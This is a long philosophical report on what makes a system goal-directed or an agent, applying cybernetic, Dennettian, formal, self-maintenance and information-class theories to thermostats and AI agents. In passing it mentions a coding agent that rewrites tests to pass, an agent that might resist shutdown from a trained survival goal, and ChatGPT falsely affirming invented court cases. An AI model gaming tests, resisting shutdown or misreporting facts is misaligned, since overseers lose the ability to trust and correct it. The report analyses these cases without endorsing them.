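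In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their best-known answer is a thought experiment, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*. A car is following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver.

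This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that purposeful behaviour must look different when a machine produces it, but a weaker answer to Taylor, because the reader knows the purpose from the start. An observer who saw only the car's path would have to work out whether it was trying to hit the man, escort him or get to the same town. Taylor wrote in a rejoinder that purposeful behaviour requires something like a desire for a result and a belief about how to get it.

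Another problem that comes up repeatedly in the later literature is that many things settle into a final state without seeking it. A pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its swing however hard someone pushes it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts it with a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Both tend toward an identifiable end, but most people would call only the woodpecker goal-directed. Rosenblueth and Wiener made this problem harder for themselves in their reply, where they extended purposeful behaviour to some passive objects, such as a compass needle. Bedau looks to value, which the cybernetic definition leaves out, to explain the difference.

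The other problem is that a system can have a goal it never reaches. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler describes a cat crouching in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. The cat is plainly after a mouse, but no signal can come from a mouse that isn't there, and the final condition never arrives. One solution is to define goals by what the cat *would* do. It would pounce if a mouse appeared, and it would eventually leave if the hole were blocked. This definition covers the cat, but an observer can no longer determine whether a system has a goal just by recording what happened.

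### Dennett's three stances

Dennett approached the problem through prediction. In essays from the 1970s and 1980s he described three strategies that people use to work out what a thing will do:

- **The physical stance** uses the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. An engineer takes it when tracing a current through a chip.
- **The design stance** assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, and doesn't need to know whether it contains springs or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken.
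- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as having the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and assumes that it will act rationally on them. People playing against a chess computer usually take this stance. They ask what a good player would do, because they could never follow the circuits or the program in time.

One can take the intentional stance toward anything. Dennett's joking example is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but people could predict that without the stance. Taking the stance is justified only when it predicts things that people couldn't easily predict otherwise. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes a 2009 passage in which Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional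 system.

That makes having goals sound like a matter of convenience. A being that could predict every particle in a chess player's body would not need to attribute goals to the player, but it seems odd that the player would stop having goals for that reason. Dennett replies that such a being would still miss something real. A person can order the same shares by phone, by letter or through a friend, and these are very different physical events. Only someone who knows what the person wants can see what they have in common.

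List keeps Dennett's test, but he treats a successful goal-based explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, he points out, a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in holding the licence. List defines an intentional agent as a system that acts toward goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a state to bring about or rank such states. On his account, a belief or desire controls an action if the system wouldn't have acted without it and would have acted with it in other similar circumstances. He thinks people have good reason to describe many AI systems as intentional agents, because a description of the algorithm alone doesn't capture what the systems can do.

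### Three formal definitions

Computer scientists have turned these ideas into definitions that someone can calculate with. Laurent Orseau and colleagues, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), start from Dennett and compare two kinds of description. A device description directly states which output follows each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts whatever actions would serve it. Given a record $h$ of a system's behaviour, Bayes' rule yields the probability that the system is an agent:

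$$P(\text{agent}\mid h)=\frac{P(\text{agent})\,P(h\mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{agent})\,P(h\mid \text{agent})+P(\text{device})\,P(h\mid \text{device})}.$$

Here $P(h\mid\text{agent})$ is an average over many possible goals, and $P(h\mid\text{device})$ is an average over many possible input-output rules. Orseau and colleagues demonstrated the method on an object moving around a small simulated grid.

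As an illustration, suppose that an observer watches a robot make five moves in a maze. The hypothesis that it is heading for its charging point gives each move a probability of 0.8, and the device hypothesis gives each move 0.4. The likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^5 = 2^5 = 32.$$

If the observer started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the odds are now 32 to 1 that the robot is an agent, a probability of about 97%. An observer who started with odds of 100 to 1 against would end up at only about 24%. The choice of device hypothesis matters just as much. If the charging point has a lamp on it, the rule "turn toward the light" might also give each move a probability of 0.8, and then the five moves don't favour either hypothesis. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see a move made when the light and the charging point lay in different directions.

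In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues make that sort of intervention part of the definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese on an icy floor, where it sometimes slips. If the ice nearly always carried the mouse the opposite way, a mouse seeking the cheese would learn to set off away from it. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't grow if someone fits a wider pipe, because its size was never a response to its effect.

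To represent this, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph with one layer for ordinary events, such as which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese, and another for the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the floor is and what policy the mouse follows. A system counts as an agent when its policy depends on the mechanisms that link its actions to some result. They also check whether that dependence remains when the result no longer leads to anything else, to distinguish results the system pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means.

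Whether a system meets the definition can depend on when someone changes the effects of its actions. If developers had trained a language model in a world where its actions had other effects, it would have learned a different policy. Once they have frozen its weights, it can adapt to changed effects only if something in its context reveals the change. A trained system could therefore count as an agent together with its training process but not on its own.

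Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They measure how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour, compared with guessing at random. The difficulty is that few systems pursue anything perfectly, so they allow for every level of success. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a utility function $U$, which scores results.
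2. For each average score that is possible, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as it can be. Call the set of these policies $\Pi_U$.
3. Find the policy in the set that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract how well random guessing would have predicted it.

For a system with policy $\pi$ that chooses among $n$ actions at each step, this gives

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right)\right],$$

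where $a_t$ is the action and $s_t$ the situation at step $t$. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being the measure of randomness in step 2.

A mouse that can see which of two sides the cheese is on scores 1 bit per choice if it always goes to the cheese, which is the maximum for two options using base-2 logarithms. It scores about 0.28 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and 0 if it does so 50% of the time. A system whose actions can't affect the result also scores 0. Oddly, a mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 1, because its behaviour is equally predictable from where the cheese is. When the goal is unknown, a researcher can search a set of candidate utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

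None of these definitions requires finding a goal inside the system. Orseau's and MacDermott's can establish only that a system is outcome-directed. Kenton's comes closer to goal-directedness, because a system that represents the effects of its actions will usually adapt when those effects change. But a system can also adapt by trial and error, without representing any results.

### Control, coherence and degrees of agency

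Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes two ways a system can adapt its behavior, habitual control and goal-directed control. Under habitual control, a system learns which actions tend to have good results in which situations. A taxi might learn that turning left at the church is good without storing anything about what lies to the left. Under goal-directed control, the system represents the value of each outcome separately from which actions lead to it, and combines the two to choose an action. If the passenger no longer wants to go to the bakery, a goal-directed taxi can change its choice at once, while a habitual one has to learn again.

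For Dung, this is the upper end of one of five dimensions. At the lower end, a system is minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps to predict it, because it seeks or maintains some state in many situations and despite disturbances. Bacteria and chess programs meet this standard. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any state, and saying that it "wants" the right answer doesn't improve our predictions. The other four dimensions are autonomy (starting to act without prompting and relying on what one has learned), efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons that one can reflect on).

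Dung doesn't assume that two systems can always be ranked by how much agency they have. A bare language model may be well described as aiming at accurate text prediction, but it does nothing until someone gives it a prompt, and it produces only text. It therefore lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy on his scale. Putting the same model into an agent loop with tools raises its efficacy without changing its weights.

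Shea's demand for coherence concerns something these dimensions don't measure directly. Attributing goals purely on the basis of behaviour already requires some coherence, because an observer couldn't identify a goal from the behaviour of a robot that packs a suitcase, unpacks it and packs it again all day. But if goals are real internal states, as Shea's distinction between goal-directedness and outcome-directedness allows, the robot might have one representation of a packed suitcase and another of an empty one, and plan very well toward whichever was active. It would be goal-directed at every moment but get nothing done. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) concludes that an account of agency based on internal representations has to add coherence as a separate requirement.

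He doesn't require perfect coherence, which would exclude people. He treats coherence as another matter of degree, measured by how sophisticated a system's mechanisms are for keeping its goals from undermining one another. Engineers could build such mechanisms into an AI system's design or try to produce them through training.

A common argument against attributing goals to language models also concerns coherence. As List reports it, a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or wordings, so its outputs don't reflect any stable belief or desire. He responds with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training could produce stable beliefs, because such beliefs may be useful for predicting text. Levinstein and Herrmann consider the question largely empirical. The argument is weaker for desires, as the earlier example of the bank robber's story suggests.

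### A thermostat under each definition

Philosophers have long used the thermostat as a test case. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed it in 1917, in connection with an idea very close to the one that Rosenblueth and colleagues later proposed. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that most people wouldn't call the thermostat a true agent, since it merely reacts. They propose that a system can be an agent only if the way it transforms information changes as a result of its own past activity.

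The table applies each definition to a simple thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on a heater below 20°C. Except where noted, the verdicts are this report's applications of the definitions, not claims made in the sources.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | purposeful | the gap between the room and the setting controls the heater |
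| Dennett | a minimal case | a goal predicts what it does, but so does a one-line rule |
| List | little evidence of agency | no explanation of it needs beliefs or desires |
| Orseau and colleagues | probably a device | a simple input-output rule predicts it perfectly |
| Kenton and colleagues | not an agent | it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room |
| MacDermott and colleagues | full marks, for a two-way choice | it always takes the option that brings the room closer to 20°C |
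| Dung | low on three dimensions, nothing on two | it maintains a state, acts unprompted and affects the room, but can't plan or reflect |
| Shea | outcome-directed only | nothing in it represents what heating leads to |
| Kagan and colleagues | not an agent | its rule never changes |

The sharpest disagreement is between Kenton's definition and MacDermott's. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the strip bends and turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so it stays on. The thermostat keeps applying the same rule while the room gets further from the temperature it used to maintain. MacDermott's measure gives the thermostat the maximum score in the correctly wired house because the action its rule produces there is always the one that serves the goal. The classification under Kenton's definition could also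 change if the system included the design process, because a manufacturer who knew about the air conditioner would have reversed the switch.

The 1943 classification also depends on what counts as "the thermostat". Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour active only if the object itself supplies the energy for it. The strip on the wall supplies almost none and only controls energy from elsewhere, so on its own it is passive, like the soaring bird in their example. The strip and the heater together are active, and therefore purposeful.

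Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, and someone who knew the system could work out the input from the output. Class II systems transform information irreversibly by a fixed rule, and may have memory. Class III systems change the rule itself. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for control that simply switches between on and off. On/off thermostats seem to fit better in Class II. If a heater switches on below 20°C, knowing that it is on doesn't tell you whether the room is at 19°C or 5°C. Many thermostats also have a little memory. They switch on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so at 20°C the heater's state depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Moving thermostats from Class I to Class II wouldn't make them agents, because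 only Class III systems can be agents on this account, but the problem suggests that the classes are harder to apply than their equations make them look.

A thermostat that can learn is classified differently under several of these definitions. Suppose it learns how quickly the house warms up and starts the heating early enough for the room to reach 20°C by seven. It then stores information about the effects of heating. If a radiator fails, it will start earlier the next day, adapting to a change in the effects of its actions. If it also compared several heating plans before choosing one, it would be goal-directed in Shea's sense, although someone else would still have chosen the temperature.

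Coherence becomes a problem as soon as there are two goals. If a house has a heater set to 22°C and a separate air conditioner set to 20°C, both will run whenever the room is at 21°C. Each device works correctly, but they counteract each other. A single controller with one target would fix this and would be a very simple coherence mechanism.

### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

That the verdict on a thermostat changes with where one draws its edges is an instance of a general problem. David Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), argue that nobody can measure a system's agency except relative to a frame of reference. They take four properties that earlier writers considered essential to agency and argue that each depends on a prior choice:

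- **Individuality.** Someone has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether an action starts inside the system depends on that boundary and on which causes one includes.
- **Having a goal.** One can describe nearly anything as pursuing some goal, like Dennett's lectern, so one needs a principle for excluding the trivial goals.
- **Adapting.** Almost everything changes in response to its inputs, so one has to say which changes count as adaptation.

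Kagan and colleagues reply in a footnote that this would make agency depend on perspective rather than on the system, so it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. This matters in practice because people attach moral and legal consequences to agency, and it would be strange if a company could stop its product from being an agent by redrawing a diagram.

But this reply is too quick, because a property can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train is moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone can check them. Once the frame is specified, the speed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Agency could be like this. Whether the learning thermostat adapts to a broken radiator is a fact about the thermostat, provided that everyone agrees on which device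 they mean.

Kagan and colleagues' measure also depends on where one draws the boundary between a system and its environment, which they acknowledge can be fuzzy, especially when one system works inside another. For example, the owner of an ordinary thermostat might turn the dial down after seeing the gas bill. If the owner is outside the system, the change of setting comes from outside and the thermostat keeps its place in their hierarchy. If the system is the whole household, its rule has changed because of its own past activity, and it belongs to Class III.

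The more troubling part of Abel's argument concerns which goals are too trivial to count, because two careful people could agree on every fact and still draw the line in different places. A simplicity requirement like those used in statistics would narrow the options, but someone still has to choose how to measure simplicity. The choice of a system's boundary is less troubling because it is usually easy to state, as when someone says whether they mean a language model's weights or the whole agent loop with its notes and tools. Dung holds that minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour, even though seeing them requires the intentional stance. This is compatible with much of what Abel and colleagues say, since the patterns can be real even if people must decide how much pattern is enough.

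### What a definition can settle and what needs measurement

If two people agree on how a simple thermostat works but disagree about whether it has a goal, they are arguing about a word, and a definition can end their argument. But a definition that counts a pendulum as goal-directed along with a woodpecker is a poor one. It fails to mark the difference people wanted it to mark, which is a reason to change it.

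AI agents are different, because nobody has a wiring diagram of them that can be read in this way. Suppose developers give a software-repairing agent a tool labelled "undo" that actually deletes the file. We can't learn from a definition of agency whether the agent will notice the first deletion and stop using the tool. That takes an experiment, and each definition requires a different test. Kenton's requires changing the effects of the agent's actions, as in this case. Orseau's requires writing down the best mechanical explanation of the system's behaviour one can think of, then seeing whether it predicts better than the hypothesis that the system is an agent. Shea's requires looking inside the network for a representation of the result, then checking whether the agent balances its goals in the same way from one task to the next. Researchers have begun to take such measurements on language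 models.

The results may conflict. A system might stop using the faulty tool at once, which would count towards agency under Kenton's definition, yet balance speed against caution differently whenever someone rewords the task, which would count against agency under Shea's. Anyone who then asked whether the system was really an agent would already have the relevant facts and would only need to say which of them they meant by "agent".

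## Whether a system's goals must originate in the system itself

Someone can accept that an AI agent represents results and plans how to reach them, and still deny that its goals are its own. This objection depends on the requirement that a system's own goals originate in the system itself, not on the word "machine". Some people think AI systems don't meet this requirement because people design them for a purpose. Others think so because AI systems don't have to keep themselves in existence.

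### The argument from design

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) presents the argument from design as a puzzle about how a robot could ever act of its own accord when engineers build it to a specification that settles its purpose and function. On this view, a Mars rover steering around a rock only extends its engineers' agency, even if its route surprises them.

Berkich thinks both sides of the debate tend to overreach. According to him, sceptics usually name a property P that any agent in its own right must have, then claim that no machine can have it, so their argument depends on the choice of P. In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker chose the first-person perspective. She argued that to form an intention is to think "I shall do A" and endorse the thought, which requires a kind of self-consciousness that no rule-governed process can produce. Berkich replies that this requirement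 is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger might be killed before he could climb it. A system may need only to represent itself and the effects of its action, which doesn't require consciousness. Baker herself later accepted that dogs and infants have a minimal kind of agency without any concept of themselves.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa focuses on where a system's goals come from. Popa imagines a program that monitors people's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. That caution makes sense only because the designers want people to seek help. Any goals the program sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the designers' larger one.

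Popa is mainly concerned with who should answer for the program's failures, and answering that question doesn't require denying that the program has goals. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed new strategies, but they still attribute the agents' conduct to identifiable people and companies.

Human goals have outside sources too. Natural selection gave people hunger, and parents pass on their religion or their loyalty to a football team. A defender of the argument can reply that natural selection has no intentions, so hunger doesn't serve anyone else's purpose. But parents do have intentions. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm, and they bring her up to love farming. Their plan explains why she wants to farm, but she is still the one who wants it. Perhaps her goal is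 her own because she could come to reject it. If so, a system's goals can come from someone else and still be its own, as long as the system can revise them.

Training can also produce a system that pursues something its maker didn't intend. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its software passes the tests, hoping that it will learn to fix faults, but it learns to rewrite the tests. Their intention doesn't determine what the agent is trying to do. But this doesn't make the goal the agent's own. A badly made watch that loses ten minutes a day doesn't work as its maker intended, but it hasn't acquired the purpose of losing time. Shea similarly holds that current AI systems lack purposes of their own, even when they start pursuing goals that aren't aligned with people's.

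In Information Age, Cochrane argues that an agent's sub-goals mean nothing without the human goals behind them. But a sub-goal can persist after the goal it served is gone. A man who takes up running to lose weight may still run years after losing it because he has come to enjoy running. Researchers can test whether an AI agent keeps working toward a sub-goal after its user cancels the task, and gives up other things to reach it. If it did, the user's wishes would no longer explain what it was doing.

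The argument from design relies on a specific property rather than on the word "machine". But it doesn't show that having a goal of one's own requires a history free of other people's intentions, and the example of the farmers' daughter suggests otherwise. So the argument can't establish that AI lacks such goals now, let alone that it always will.

### How staying alive could give a system goals

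The argument from self-maintenance is based on what a system must do to continue existing. In an influential 2009 version, *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that an agent must meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system maintains its own boundary with its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an observer had to draw every boundary, a second observer would have to draw the first one's, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some things must draw their own boundaries. This would also answer part of Abel's argument that agency depends on where an observer draws the boundaries.

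Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. It need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff also fall in much the same way, but the diver began the fall by changing the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

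$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\subset Q.$$

$S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ treat the agent and environment alike, but the equation for $p$, the conditions that the agent can change, does not. For some period $T$, a diver's muscles change $p$ by pushing off from solid ground, and the environment typically does nothing comparable.

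Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions by a norm or goal it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
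| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The bacterium's norm comes from autopoiesis, or self-production, an idea that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its components, including the membrane, and the membrane holds the components together so that the reactions can continue. This cycle runs down without matter and energy from outside. Sugar helps keep it going and poison can stop it, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Unlike a stone, the bacterium has to act to continue existing, and swimming toward sugar is one of the things it needs to do.

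It is harder to show that needing something gives a system a goal. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns. It needs oxygen, but few people would say that getting oxygen is its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the flame doesn't regulate its own supply. That is a fair answer, but it means that self-maintenance gives a system goals only if the system also controls its behaviour. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, also finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how this school of thought defines value and norms.

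Biologists disagree about whether even organisms have purposes. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell describes agency as acting for reasons of one's own and says that all living organisms can act as causes. Svensson argues in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology* (2026) that biologists should drop both concepts. If Svensson is right, the bacterium is a less certain example of a system with goals, and its contrast with AI is weaker.

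People also have goals that don't help them survive, and a hunger striker has one that threatens survival. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that norms can come from self-sustaining psychological and cultural forms of life, as well as from biological needs. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces such a progression from self-maintaining protocells (very simple cell-like systems) to human autonomy. But if a self-sustaining pattern of thought or custom can be a source of goals, it is less obvious why a pattern that an AI agent sustained through its saved notes couldn't be one.

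### Whether current AI systems maintain themselves

Cochrane argues in Information Age that people have goals because they care about things, as when someone gets hungry at lunchtime and goes to a bakery for a sandwich. He considers an AI agent unlikely to care about anything independently, because its activity doesn't develop out of keeping a body alive. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about mainstream AI systems, arguing that constraints alone can't produce desires or values.

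This explains how living things may have come to have goals, but it doesn't show that goals can't arise in another way. All natural eyes grew from living tissue, yet a camera can form an image. *Agency as a functional kind* says the essential property of an agent is that it models the results of its actions. Cochrane could accept that an AI agent does this and still deny that any of the results matter to it. He would then need to explain why things can matter only to something that keeps itself alive. Biological theories of consciousness use some of the same ideas to explain experience rather than goals.

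The claim that current systems lack the property is better supported. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity doesn't produce or even directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it partly fails the asymmetry condition because it isn't the origin and sustained source of its interactions. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to get anything done. They accept that language models comfortably count as agents if the mind is defined as the processing of representations.

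Activity can now affect some models more directly than this suggests, as with Cursor's regularly updated coding model and the model that edited a copy of its own weights. But neither model had to do anything to continue existing. The weights of Cursor's model could sit unused on a disk for a year without harm. Bacterial spores and frozen embryos can also survive long periods of near-inactivity, so this ability alone doesn't distinguish models from living things. The more important difference is that an active bacterium rebuilds itself, while a running language model doesn't rebuild the computer it runs on.

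Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is already alive by any working definition based on biology. Even if that is right, calling a system alive doesn't show that it has goals, just as calling it a machine doesn't show that it has none. Trying to survive wouldn't be enough to show that a system's goals originate in the system itself, either. In HKU Bulletin, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that survival could be among the goals AI acquires. An agent might resist being shut down because training gave it that goal, even though engineers did all the work of keeping it running. By contrast, a bacterium's survival depends on its own activity, whether or not it represents survival as a goal.

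Shea also contrasts organisms' own purposes with the purposes imposed on present AI, but he doesn't tie the difference to biology. In a summary of his 2026 *Mind & Language* paper, "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", he writes that purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that current AI systems lack this synergy. He also considers coherence between an agent's goals important, but not enough, since people could impose a perfectly coherent set. Shea thinks that AI could come to have purposes of its own and already sees "tiny hints" of this. Developers could also choose to avoid it and keep building more powerful tools.

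### Whether optimisation prevents a system from following norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) makes a different argument, which would apply even to a system that kept itself alive. Sarma defines an agent as something that norms can govern, and distinguishes norms from rules. A programmer can write down a rule against printing a certain word, but the norm against asserting things without evidence applies in countless situations that nobody has listed. Sarma gives the example of lawyers who filed a brief in an American court that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT to check, it replied that the cases were real.

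Sarma thinks following norms requires two abilities. The first, incommensurability, is the ability to treat some boundaries as absolute instead of weighing them against benefits. The second, apophatic responsiveness, is the ability to stop immediately when such a boundary is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Whatever triggers the stop can't depend on further reasoning, because that reasoning would need its own monitor, and so on. Sarma contrasts a pilot who stops relying on contradictory instruments with an autopilot that keeps calculating.

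Sarma argues that language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can't have these abilities. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single score. Training then adjusts the first model's weights to raise that score. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Sarma also claims that maximising an objective determines every step the system takes, so that nothing outside the maximisation could make it stop.

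But that claim confuses how developers train a model with how it runs. In simplified form, training searches for the weights

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $r(x,y)$ is its score. When someone later uses the model, the computer draws an answer from $p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)$. Nothing in that step calculates $r$ or searches for the answer that would maximise it. Training on a single score also doesn't guarantee that the finished system weighs everything on a single scale. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced the human beings who, in Sarma's view, can treat some boundaries as absolute.

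Sarma could point out that a language model always has some chance of violating a given norm, because it normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. But people sometimes break promises they consider sacred, and Sarma allows that human agents vary in how well they follow norms. If an occasional failure doesn't show that a person lacks that ability, it doesn't show that a model lacks it either.

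Training signals can also come from sources other than human rankings. Barandiaran and Almendros describe Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revised versions. A later stage still uses a reward, so the method keeps the single scale.

An agent loop also contains ordinary program code, which can stop everything when a check fails, without comparing expected values. Autopilots have such checks. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and made their readings inconsistent. Sarma would probably say that these checks follow rules, not norms. That leaves open whether a trained network could recognise a violation that nobody had listed, which experiments could test.

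Sarma therefore identifies a property but doesn't establish that current systems lack it or that having goals requires it. A cat can hunt a mouse without following standards of evidence, and a system that really did maximise an objective at every step would clearly be pursuing a goal. Sarma says "cannot" only about systems based on optimisation. The two conditions apply to any kind of system, so an AI built differently might meet them.

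### Artificial systems that had to maintain themselves

The self-maintenance argument gives some support to the claim that AI does not yet have purposes of its own, because present systems clearly don't maintain themselves as organisms do. How much support it gives depends on whether self-maintenance is necessary for having such purposes. The claim that AI *cannot* have them also requires a reason why nobody could build a self-maintaining artificial system. Barandiaran and colleagues don't offer one, and they state that the organisation they describe is "not restricted to living organisms".

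Jaeger (2023), in *Why artificial "agents" are not (and won't be) proper agents*, makes the stronger claim. He argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas algorithms exist in a computational environment with target functions. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026) covers his related argument that people couldn't seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. But the contrast with algorithms doesn't by itself rule out every artificial agent, because an algorithm is a procedure, and the physical system that carries it out would have to maintain itself.

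A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger doesn't come close, since it stays intact when the battery runs out. An AI agent would come closer if it earned money to rent its own server and the hosting company would delete it if it couldn't pay. Some results of its activity would help it continue to exist and others would end it, though it wouldn't make any of its own parts.

Suppose that a robot's parts wore out every few weeks, and that it had to find materials, make replacements and fit them, changing its behaviour whenever supplies ran low. It would maintain its own body, actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings, and succeed or fail by a standard that came from its own needs. It would be hard to deny that it met all three conditions. It might still rely on people for some materials, but that alone wouldn't disqualify it, since people also rely on farmers for food.

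Popa would probably disagree. Popa considers artificial life forms that can reproduce, and argues that the goals of the research project would explain even their offspring. But breeders' goals explain much about a sheepdog, and its hunger is still its own. If the researchers closed their laboratory and forgot about the robot, it would still need parts and go looking for them. Its own needs would explain what it did then, even though the project explained why it existed. On the self-maintenance account, staying in working order would be a purpose of the robot's own. If its owners also had it sort parcels, that could remain only their purpose.

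## Theories of memory, feedback and integration inside a system

Another group of theories concerns how information moves through a system. Depending on the theory, it matters whether the system keeps a record of its past, whether signals return to parts they have already passed through, or whether many parts can use the same information. Most of these are theories of consciousness, although people sometimes cite them as reasons to deny that AI has goals. Kagan and colleagues, however, propose their three classes as a test for agency.

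### Kagan and colleagues' three classes

Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They want a condition that can be checked in any system, whether made of neurons or silicon, by looking at how the system transforms its input over time.

They express the three classes introduced earlier as equations. In a Class I system, the output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise:

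$$R(t)=\alpha(t)\,I(t)+\varepsilon(t).$$

Here $I(t)$ is the input at time $t$, $R(t)$ is the output and $\varepsilon(t)$ is random error. The factor $\alpha(t)$ may drift, but the input never affects it, so dividing the output by $\alpha(t)$ recovers the input, apart from the error.

A Class II system applies a fixed transformation $\mathcal{T}$ that can lose information for good, for example by comparing the input with a threshold:

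$$R(t)=\mathcal{T}[I(t)]+\varepsilon(t).$$

It may also have memory. In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes after each output, according to an update rule $\mathcal{G}$:

$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t).$$

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a noise is louder than 60 decibels, and raises its threshold by 5 decibels each time it sounds. A noise of 63 decibels will set it off the first time but not the second. Kagan and colleagues consider this kind of change necessary for agency but not sufficient. The alarm shows why it isn't sufficient, since the alarm changes in this way but is not an agent.

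Simulated circuits illustrate the classes. The output of the Class I device followed the input immediately. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Its output lagged behind the input, and the same voltage produced different currents depending on earlier inputs. The Class III device, a memristor with extra adaptive parts, also became more sensitive as the test went on.

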